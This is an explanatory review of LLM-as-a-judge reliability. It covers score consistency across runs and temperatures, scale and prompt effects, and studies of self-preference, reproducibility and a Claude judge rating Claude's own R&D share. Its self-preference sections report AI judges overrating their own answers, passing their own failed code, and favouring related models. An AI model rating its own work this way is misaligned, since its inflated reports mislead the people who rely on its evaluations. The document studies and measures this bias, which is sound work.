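A run's loading is how strongly it is linked to the underlying judgement, and its error variance is how noisy it is. Omega is calculated from the loadings and error variances of all the runs, and is 1 if there is no noise. Three language models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, picked the best of five responses to each of 55 questions. They did this 100 times at each of several temperatures. Omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, and Schroeder and Wood-Doughty regard values below 0.7 as questionable at best.

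These values are hard to interpret for a single run. If all runs are equally good, the formula for omega reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula, so it gives the reliability of the 100 runs combined. An omega of 0.7 would then imply a reliability of about 0.02 for one run, which is implausibly low. Omega is also meant for numerical scores, but these judges chose among letters from A to E that had no order. The values are therefore not comparable with the alphas above, and they are weak evidence about five-point ratings. But the type of task clearly mattered. When the same judges had the right answer and only had to mark a response correct or incorrect, omega was 0.99.

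Newer judges seem more consistent. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested three GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3 Flash on yes-or-no criteria. Even at a temperature of 1, Fleiss' kappa between repeated runs ranged from 0.886 to 0.969. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges, including several versions of Claude, score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. At a temperature of 0.7, nine judges reached a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two runs.

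The low figures from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about a current judge because they come from small or freely downloadable models that better ones have since overtaken. The newer results are encouraging, but they concern yes-or-no criteria and essay marks. None of these studies repeated five-point ratings of open-ended answers with a 2026 model. A team can measure its own judge's consistency by running it three times on the same answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs, and the extra runs made no significant difference to their estimates of consistency.

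### What happens at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't always eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict flipped when it repeated a task. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, and on one of them it flipped half the time. This is probably because the provider's computers process requests in batches, and the rounding in their calculations differs slightly each time. If a 4 and a 5 are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which score the model gives.

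In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), an LLM judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's scores was 0.07 at a temperature of 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The judge's average scores matched the expected order about equally well at all three temperatures, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. The answers came from three widely separated levels, which made them fairly easy to order, and two similar versions of an assistant would be harder.

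Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning off sampling makes a judge less accurate. Their evidence is from the yes-or-no task, where accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.2 for Qwen3, compared with an average sampled run. No loss was larger than the standard deviation between sampled runs, so the losses may be due to chance. There is stronger evidence for taking a majority vote of three sampled runs, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, temperature made almost no difference to agreement with human markers.

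A fixed score can also give a false impression of certainty. In the study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, omega was exactly 1 at a temperature of 0 because every run gave the same result. They call this "fixed randomness". The judge repeats one possible verdict, which hides how likely the others were. B's answer to question 12 would get a 5 every time, although the judge gave a 4 a probability of 45%.

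### Ties near the top of the scale

LLM judges, like people, tend to crowd their scores near the top of the scale, which produces many ties. Girrbach and colleagues took pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had preferred one to the other, and had LLM judges score each answer separately. On the ten-point scale, the preferred answers often got more than 8, but the judges Qwen2.5 70B and Selene also gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

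The table shows how often three of the 12 judges put the two answers in the same order as GPT-4, gave them the same score, or put them in the opposite order.

| Judge | Scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
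| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The ten-point scale produced fewer ties for all 12 judges, but the extra distinctions were not always useful. If a coin toss decided every tie, Llama would agree with GPT-4 on about 71% of pairs on the five-point scale and 75% on the ten-point scale. Qwen2.5 would stay at about 61%, and InternLM at about 51%. For InternLM, the longer scale turned ties into agreements and disagreements in almost equal numbers, as guessing would.

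Girrbach and colleagues then tried to get finer scores by weighting them by the models' probabilities. They compared these with ordinary ten-point scores, with ties broken at random, on ten collections of answer pairs. Weighting raised average accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 74% to 80% for Phi-4 and from 78% to 82% for Selene. But it lowered accuracy from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B, whose probabilities were a poor guide to quality. The method failed completely with Prometheus because the model did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number.

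Another method was to ask the judge whether the answer was good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Prometheus failed here too. The method was 74% to 78% accurate for the other four judges, but most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they were less useful for measuring how good an answer was. The last method was a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. A probe on Qwen3 14B reached 78%, which suggests that the model had information about quality that its probabilities did not show. Building a probe requires access to the model's internal workings and training examples of better and worse answers.

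The finer scores were better at ranking answers than at matching an existing rating. Most of their correlations with five-point ratings by people or GPT-4 hardly changed: Phi-4's stayed at 0.59, Llama's went from 0.61 to 0.60 and Selene's from 0.63 to 0.64. In the running example, probability-weighted scores could therefore help show which of the two versions is better, but they would not make an average of 4.5 more meaningful.

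### The length of the scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM and human scores matched most closely on a 0–5 scale. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items on three scales. The items came from six collections, with tasks ranging from comparing the meaning of two sentences to rating chatbot answers. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the LLMs' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

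The advantage of the 0–5 scale was small and did not hold for every task. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for chatbot answers and on the 0–100 scale for sentence similarity, though each of these tasks had only 25 items. Li and colleagues also tested two of the models at four temperatures each, and the 0–5 scale gave the highest agreement in five of these eight tests and tied for highest in a sixth.

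The weak result on the 0–10 scale may be partly due to the students, who agreed with one another least on that scale, while the LLMs agreed with one another most. All raters could also use fractions such as 3.5, which gave the 0–5 scale many more than six possible scores, so the study compares the ranges of the scales more than the number of grades on each.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that language models' ratings were slightly closer to human ratings on finer scales. Ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated more than 500 sentences for sentiment and more than 500 for toxicity. They used two coarse scales (1 to 7 and −3 to 3) and two fine ones (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100). After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average distance from the human ratings was 0.44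 points on the fine scales and 0.55 on the coarse ones.

The scale from −3 to 3 caused much of the problem. Judges using it rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" when it was meant to be halfway between harmless and extremely toxic. Switching among the other three scales changed the average toxicity rating by only 0.07 points.

The two studies' results could both hold, even though the shortest range did best in one and fine steps did better in the other. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff used whole numbers on their coarse scales. A short range with decimals did well in both studies. So did 0–100, which came a close second in the first and was one of the two better scales in the second. Neither study tested whole numbers from 1 to 5, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not rate the quality of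 AI answers, so the two studies give a team little reason to abandon the five-point scale.

The studies found that the choice of scale matters more when the task leaves more room for judgement. In the study by Li and colleagues, the same model's scores on different scales had an average intraclass correlation of about 0.95 for toxicity and 0.74 for chatbot answers. An average of 4 out of 5 is therefore not equivalent to 80 out of 100, even from the same model.

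Both studies also found large differences between models. On the 0–5 scale, the correlation with the students' scores was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B, a gap more than four times the one between the best and worst scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variation, but changing the scale moved their average ratings slightly more than changing the model did (0.13 points against 0.11), largely because of the −3 to 3 scale. No model was consistently the best. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale.

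### The wording of the prompt

More detailed instructions help most when the scale is unclear. For toxicity, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts, which explained the scores and gave examples, raised the judges' agreement with the human ratings from an alpha of 0.910 to 0.941. Much of this gain came from clarifying the −3 to 3 scale. For sentiment, where agreement was already about 0.96, the extra detail made no difference.

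A longer prompt can also make a judge stricter. In another part of the study, the judges used an answer key to mark a model's answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. Their accuracy averaged about 96.5% and changed little with the prompt. But wrong answers marked correct made up 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt, compared with 52% with the longest. If the team scores version A with one prompt and version B with a more detailed one, B could look worse because of the prompt.

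Detailed prompts don't necessarily make scores more repeatable. When Haldar and Hockenmaier added examples and asked the judges to think step by step, Qwen3's alpha between runs fell from 0.788 to 0.780, and the other two models' alphas hardly changed either.

Rewording the scoring instructions can change how harshly judges score relative to one another. Sunkavalli rewrote the instructions in English and Portuguese and ranked the judges from harshest to most lenient. The ranking stayed much the same in Portuguese, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but changed considerably in English, where the correlation was 0.56.

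Scores also depend on whether the judge rates several criteria at once. A good overall impression can raise all of an answer's scores, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria that remained after allowing for essay quality. Asking for each score in a separate request cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 among the cheaper judges. A questionnaire with five criteria would then need five requests per answer.

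### Consistent but wrong

Repeating a measurement can't correct an error that is the same every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports both the share of responses that get exactly the same score from its judges in three runs and the judges' agreement with human ratings.

Norman and colleagues found that a model can be both consistent and biased when it compares answers in pairs. At a temperature of 0, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent, with a repeat reliability of 0.992, but answers in one position won about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and its favoured position won about 62% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, however, showed almost no preference for either position. A judge that rates one answer at a time can't have this bias, but it can favour a friendly tone just as consistently.

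The GPT-5.4 models' and Gemini 3 Flash's scores also matched their own repeat scores more closely than they matched human markers' scores. Kappa was at least 0.886 between repeated runs, compared with 0.56 to 0.75 between the models and human markers.

In Sunkavalli's results, differences between runs made up only 7.8% of the variation in essay scores, so averaging any number of runs from one judge removes only that share. Another 16.7% came from some judges being harsher than others overall, and 14.3% from judges disagreeing about particular essays. On average, the most lenient judge scored the essays 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest scored them 189 points below. Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved a judge's average by no more than 9 points.

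In other cases, LLM judges score too high. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLM judges with three clinically trained experts on replies to people seeking mental health support. The LLMs systematically gave higher scores than the experts on a five-point scale. They agreed well with the experts on how much guidance and information a reply contained, but less reliably on empathy, safety and relevance. Newer models have since replaced the judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the size of the inflation may have changed.

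If the judge is equally generous to A and B, the comparison between them still holds, but errors about particular answers can distort it. Suppose one of B's answers mentions a menu that doesn't exist, and the judge treats the menu as real. It may give that answer a 5 in all of a hundred runs, and the probability-weighted score would also be close to 5.

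## Does a model rate its own answers too highly?

A model that grades its own answers may repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. It may also favour them because they are its own. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants.

A high self-score doesn't prove self-preference. If a model rates 100 of its own answers and the average is 4.7, the answers may deserve that score, or the model may give 4.7 to almost anything. To distinguish these possibilities from self-preference, researchers need to know how good the answers are and how highly the model rates answers it didn't write.

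### Scores, ranks and wrong answers

Two common measures keep the answer fixed and change the judge:

score bias = score from the answer's own model − average score from other judges

rank bias = average rank from other judges − rank from the answer's own model

A positive number means the model favours its own answer. Rank 1 is the best rank. Suppose the assistant's model and two other models each answer question 12, and each then scores all three answers.

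| Judge | Assistant's answer | Second model's answer | Third model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's model | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second model | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Third model | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The assistant's model gives its own answer a 3, while the others give it a 4, so its score bias is −1 and it appears to underrate itself. But it ranks its own answer first, while the others rank it second, so its rank bias is +1. The two biases have opposite signs because the assistant's model scores harshly, averaging 2 compared with 4 for each of the others. It scores its own answer one point above its average, while the others give that answer exactly their average score.

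Score bias matters to a team that publishes its model's average self-score, but rank bias matters more to a team that uses the judge to choose between models, because it isn't affected when the judge is harsh on all answers. Rank bias doesn't show how much answers differ in quality, though, since two answers one place apart may be nearly equal or very different.

Another measure is how much more often a judge passes its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, on tasks with a known result. A simpler statistic is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answer to a competitor's, but this can't show bias by itself because the best model should win most of its comparisons.

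### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions from practising US physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, in random order and with the models' names hidden. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked the eight answers from best to worst with no ties.

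On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, but some gave their own answers higher scores than the others did and some gave them lower scores.

| Judge | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (points) | Comparisons in which it preferred its own answer |
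|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra resembles the harsh judge in the example. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher. The last column is a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 nearly always preferred its own answers, but the panel also ranked them best. Qwen 3.5 122B usually preferred other models' answers to its own, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower than it did.

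The eight score biases average 0.17 points. If each judge is equally harsh to all answers, its harshness doesn't affect this average, because it lowers the judge's own score bias and raises the other seven by the same amount in total. A gain of 0.17 points is compatible with a gain of 1.22 positions because the models ranked second to sixth had average scores between 4.08 and 4.33, so a small bonus could move an answer past several others.

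The rank figure is also slightly inflated, because every judge that promotes its own answer pushes the others down. If all eight judges promoted their own answers equally, a promotion of 1.07 places would produce the measured 1.22.

Self-preference here is measured against the opinions of other models. A blinded review by physicians is still incomplete, so a judge that disagrees with the other seven about its own answer may sometimes be right. The judges also showed self-preference in 200 simulated patient consultations, with an average rank bias of 0.53 to 0.62 positions, depending on how much of the conversation they saw.

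### Human scores as the reference

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to allow for differences in quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored each answer on six criteria, most of them on a five-point scale. The nine models also scored the answers. In simplified form, the statistical model for each judge is

judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the answer is its own) + d (if a related model wrote it)

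Here a reflects how generously the judge scores overall, b measures how closely its scores follow the human ones, c is self-preference, and d is preference for models of the same family. The full version also allows for differences between criteria.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.8. If people give an unrelated model's answer a 4, the formula predicts that the judge will give it a 4.2. If the judge gives its own answers of the same quality an average of 4.4, then c is 0.2.

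Self-preference was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and close to zero for two older Claude models. It was negative for Llama 3 8B, largely because it scored its own answers low on faithfulness to the source text. Spiliopoulou and colleagues say the self-preference is comparable to a difference of 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, or about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. That is slightly more than B's lead of 0.08 in the authors' ratings.

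These estimates depend on how well the human scores measure quality, and agreement between the raters was low (average alpha 0.28). If a judge's answers were better in ways the raters missed, the analysis would count the difference as self-preference. However, the results were similar when models from other families supplied the reference scores.

In the running example, versions A and B use the same model, so self-preference should mostly cancel out when the team compares them, unless B's new instructions make its answers less like the model's usual writing. The bias is a bigger problem if the team compares its assistant with a competitor's or publishes 4.7 as a measure of quality.

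### Credit for failed criteria

A judge using a rubric of yes-or-no criteria doesn't have to decide what a 4 means. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether such criteria prevent self-preference. A program could check the answers in two of the paper's three datasets. One contained instructions such as "no commas", and the other, LiveCodeBench, contained coding problems with 5,685 automatic tests. Twelve models produced answers and judged whether each answer met each criterion.

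Pombal and colleagues calculated how often each judge marked a criterion as met when its own answer had failed it, then divided that rate by the judge's rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding problems, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

A judge can have a high ratio while making few mistakes overall, as GPT-5 did when it judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly. For example, a judge that passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20. On the instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were too uncertain to rule out chance.

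The third dataset, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. No program can check whether an answer meets these criteria, so the majority vote of five large models served as the reference. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 too many. If the scales convert proportionally, GPT-5's excess is about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Two Llama models, by contrast, were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models.

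Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, so a team's ratings of tone may be more vulnerable to it than its ratings of fact. A written rubric isn't enough to prevent the bias. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the average rank bias was 1.22 positions with scoring criteria and 1.26 without them.

On the dataset of instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria or gave an overall score. Pairwise comparison can reveal smaller differences in quality, but it's risky when only one of the two answers is the judge's own.

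### Favouritism or a hard question?

A judge may pass its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. A model that got a maths problem wrong will probably struggle to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using a control that earlier studies lacked.

They first had a judge compare its own wrong or inferior answer with a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also failed on that question. The measure of self-preference is

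probability of choosing its own failed answer − probability of choosing another model's failed answer

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only 19 percentage points were specific to its own. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

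Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the results remained statistically significant. On two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were less likely to choose an inferior summary if it was their own than if another model had written it.

The small average remainder isn't a safe estimate for current judges, because the models tested are old and the excess often grew with model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, it rose steadily from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. For open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answers were inferior, so those results depend on their judgments being right.

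Pombal and colleagues applied a similar control to a newer model, GPT-5, using 8,794 HealthBench criteria that both it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed according to the reference. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass its own failures as Claude's. On the coding problems, they grouped answers by how hard they were to judge, and the same ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Difficulty explains much of the bias in older models, but not all of GPT-5's.

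More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, asking judges to reason step by step reduced it for some models and increased it for others. GPT-5's ratio on the instructions was about the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

Under either explanation, a team checking whether its assistant's answers are right will see wrong answers rated too highly, but the remedies differ. Using an equally able model from another company as the judge may remove favouritism, but that model will often fail on the same hard questions. Those questions require a more capable judge or an answer key.

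### Judges that favour other models

Some judges are biased against their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models scored all the answers from 0 to 10, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good.

The judges saw each pair of equal answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge's bias is how often it chose its own answer both times, minus how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, these rates were 74.1% and 43.4%, a bias of about +0.31. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of about −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias.

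In a deliberately difficult sample, people agreed with about 80% of the labels marking pairs of answers as equal or unequal in quality, so some pairs labelled equal probably differed. Such errors could create a bias in either direction, but they are unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down its own answers here but passed its own failed code 1.78 times as often as unrelated models' code. A model's bias on one task is therefore a poor guide to its bias on another, so a team can't correct its own scores by subtracting a figure from a paper.

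### What could cause self-preference

One proposed cause is familiar wording. A judge's own text has low *perplexity*, meaning the judge can easily predict each next word, and earlier studies found that judges score predictable text higher. Pombal and colleagues tested this on nine judges by comparing answers with similar perplexity. The ratio on the coding problems was still 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of answers, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The ratio on HealthBench was 1.03, but the judges had shown little self-preference there to begin with.

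In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models choose story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 elements and repeated the task 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had made them. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

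Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Such a judge can appear to favour itself if its selections are weak, because the other judges mark them down and it doesn't. The average self-preference was also no longer statistically significant when they kept all ten judges but let the size of the bias vary between them.

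Chae and colleagues take the result as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, since a model's own choices should be familiar to it. The result rules out familiar choices as a strong cause in this task, but it provides little evidence about familiar wording. All the models chose from the same sentences, so no judge saw text it had written. If familiar wording causes self-preference, the bias should disappear under these conditions, as it did.

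Another possible cause is self-recognition. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine judges to identify which answers they had written. On the coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they identified correctly and 0.72 for those that they didn't. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because rating an answer highly may lead a judge to identify it as its own.

A label naming the source of a selection can change its score even when the label is false. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took selections that each judge had rated about equally and told the judge that each came from itself or from "another language model". Half the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than the same selections labelled as another model's, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02 points. Most judges both raised the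 scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's.

The effect was weaker for research proposals rated from 1 to 10. A "self" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

However, Ansari and colleagues found self-preference even in their main experiment, which hid the models' names. When they showed the names for 200 questions, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The two studies' results may differ because "your own selection" is unambiguous, while a judge may not recognize a product name as its own. If a team asks a chatbot to rate an answer it has just given in the same conversation, the chat history labels the answer as its own just as clearly.

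Answer length probably isn't the main cause of self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 points higher. But their measure of bias compares different judges' ratings of the same answer, so if all judges favor long answers equally, the effect cancels out. A judge could still seem biased if it favored long answers more than the other judges did and also wrote long answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues adjusted for how each judge's ratings vary with length, and their estimates of self-preference hardly changed.

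A model's bias toward its own answers may grow or shrink with length, depending on the task. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on longer answers in two datasets. Ansari and colleagues found less self-preference on longer answers to single questions, but more in consultations that were longer than usual.

### Models from the same family

Models from the same developer often share training data and habits of style, so a related model may not be an independent judge. Pombal and colleagues measured bias towards related models separately from self-preference by leaving out the judge's own answers. On the coding problems, GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed for its relative GPT-oss-120B as for unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 9.0 for GPT-5's failures and 6.0 for its own, so its leniency evidently didn't depend on recognising its own work. Related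 models may misread code in similar ways, or find the same kinds of solution convincing.

Not all judges favour models from their own family. On HealthBench, Llama and Claude judges rated related models less leniently than unrelated ones. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favoured related models, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Ansari and colleagues report an average family bias of 1.27 positions, but this includes judges' ratings of their own answers, so it doesn't show whether they also favoured other models in their family.

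Pombal and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured models trained on text that the judges had generated. A judge from a different company may therefore still favour the model it rates.

### When a developer's model supplies the rating

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July. Claude investigated how the work was done, and a separate Claude judge assigned each type of task a level of automation.

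The scale, from the research group Epoch AI, has six levels, AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL4, apparently the level described as "led", AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. At AL5, AI needs no person. In February, Claude led under 1% of the work. By August, over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none was fully autonomous.

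These levels measure how much of the work Claude did, not how well, so the experiments on self-preference don't apply directly. But a Claude judge may still give Claude too much credit, and using a separate copy doesn't make the judge independent. The 26% is particularly sensitive to where the judge draws the line between collaborating and leading, because nearly two-thirds of the work lay between those two thresholds.

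By a rough calculation, if the degree of automation follows a bell curve and a generous judge places every task 0.2 standard deviations too high, a true share of 20% would be measured as 26%. The rise from under 1% is much harder to explain by generosity, because it corresponds to a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations and a constant bias would affect both months equally, provided that Anthropic used the same method for both. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor measures like this one.

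In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, and the models preferred their own output to human work that people judged better. This could be self-preference, but the models may also be unable to recognise work of a standard they can't produce, or they may prefer machine-written text in general. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which LLM judges favoured AI-written clinical answers over human ones, partly because of their length and language. Epoch AI could test these explanations by having each model compare the human work with another model's output that is similar in quality to its own. If the model still chose the weaker output, self-preference would not be the reason.

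## Does the result hold when the study is repeated?

If authors or a model favour their own answers, the bias is hard to detect from that study alone. Repeating the study with other raters can expose the bias and show whether the first result was due to chance. But the result of a five-point study can mean its scores, its ranking of the systems or its conclusion, and a repeat may confirm one of these without confirming the others.

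### Scores, order and conclusions

Suppose two colleagues from another department rate the 100 answers in the running example, where the authors' averages were 4.86 for A and 4.94 for B. If the colleagues' averages are 4.30 for A and 4.50 for B, their ratings still support the claim that B beats A, but not the claim that the assistant scores nearly 5. If their averages are 4.90 for A and 4.84 for B, the scores are almost the same as the authors', but A is now ahead.

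A lead of 0.08 points was weak evidence and justified only the conclusion that the ratings couldn't show which version was better. A repeat that puts A slightly ahead reverses the order but is consistent with that conclusion.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measures reproducibility by *stable ranking probability*, the chance that a repeat preserves the direction of every statistically significant difference in the first study. The measure is strict, because one reversal among many pairs of systems counts as a failure. But it ignores differences that were not significant, so a study too small to find any significant differences passes automatically, as the two authors' comparison of A and B would.

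The ratings behind this work came from professional translators, who marked errors in machine translations instead of giving scores from 1 to 5. Even with this training, when two of them assessed the same documents, their rankings agreed on only about 85% of pairs of English–German systems and 93% of English–Chinese pairs. Rankings were more stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document, as the two authors do with A's and B's answers.

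### How far the scores move

Most of the evidence on repeated ratings comes from ReproHum, a project in which laboratories in several countries reran published human evaluations of language systems, and from ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks that collected the results. The laboratories work from materials supplied by the original authors and don't discuss their repeats with one another. At first they tried to match every detail of the original, but they later decided this was unachievable and reasoned that a sound evaluation should give similar results despite small differences.

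To compare such repeats, Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out measures for single scores, sets of scores, labels and findings. The measure for single scores is a coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by their mean. It includes corrections for the very small number of studies:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here n is the number of studies, m is the mean of their scores, and s* is the standard deviation divided by a correction factor, which is 0.798 for two studies. A CV* of 0 means the scores are identical.

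*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a 2022 experiment by Yao and colleagues. In the original experiment, five people rated questions and answers about children's stories for readability on a scale of 1 to 5, and the system under test averaged 4.71. With five new raters, it averaged 3.85.

1. Subtract 1 from each score, so that the scale starts at zero. The scores become 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28.
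2. Calculate the standard deviation, which is 0.608, and divide it by 0.798 to get 0.762.
3. Divide 0.762 by 3.28 to get 0.2323.
4. Multiply by 1.125 (the correction for two studies) and by 100 to get 26.14.

With two studies, the corrections almost cancel out, so the coefficient is close to the gap between the scores as a percentage of their mean (0.86 / 3.28 = 26.2%). Without subtracting 1 from each score, it would be about 20%, only because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0.

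| Source of the questions and answers | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| System by Yao and colleagues | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |

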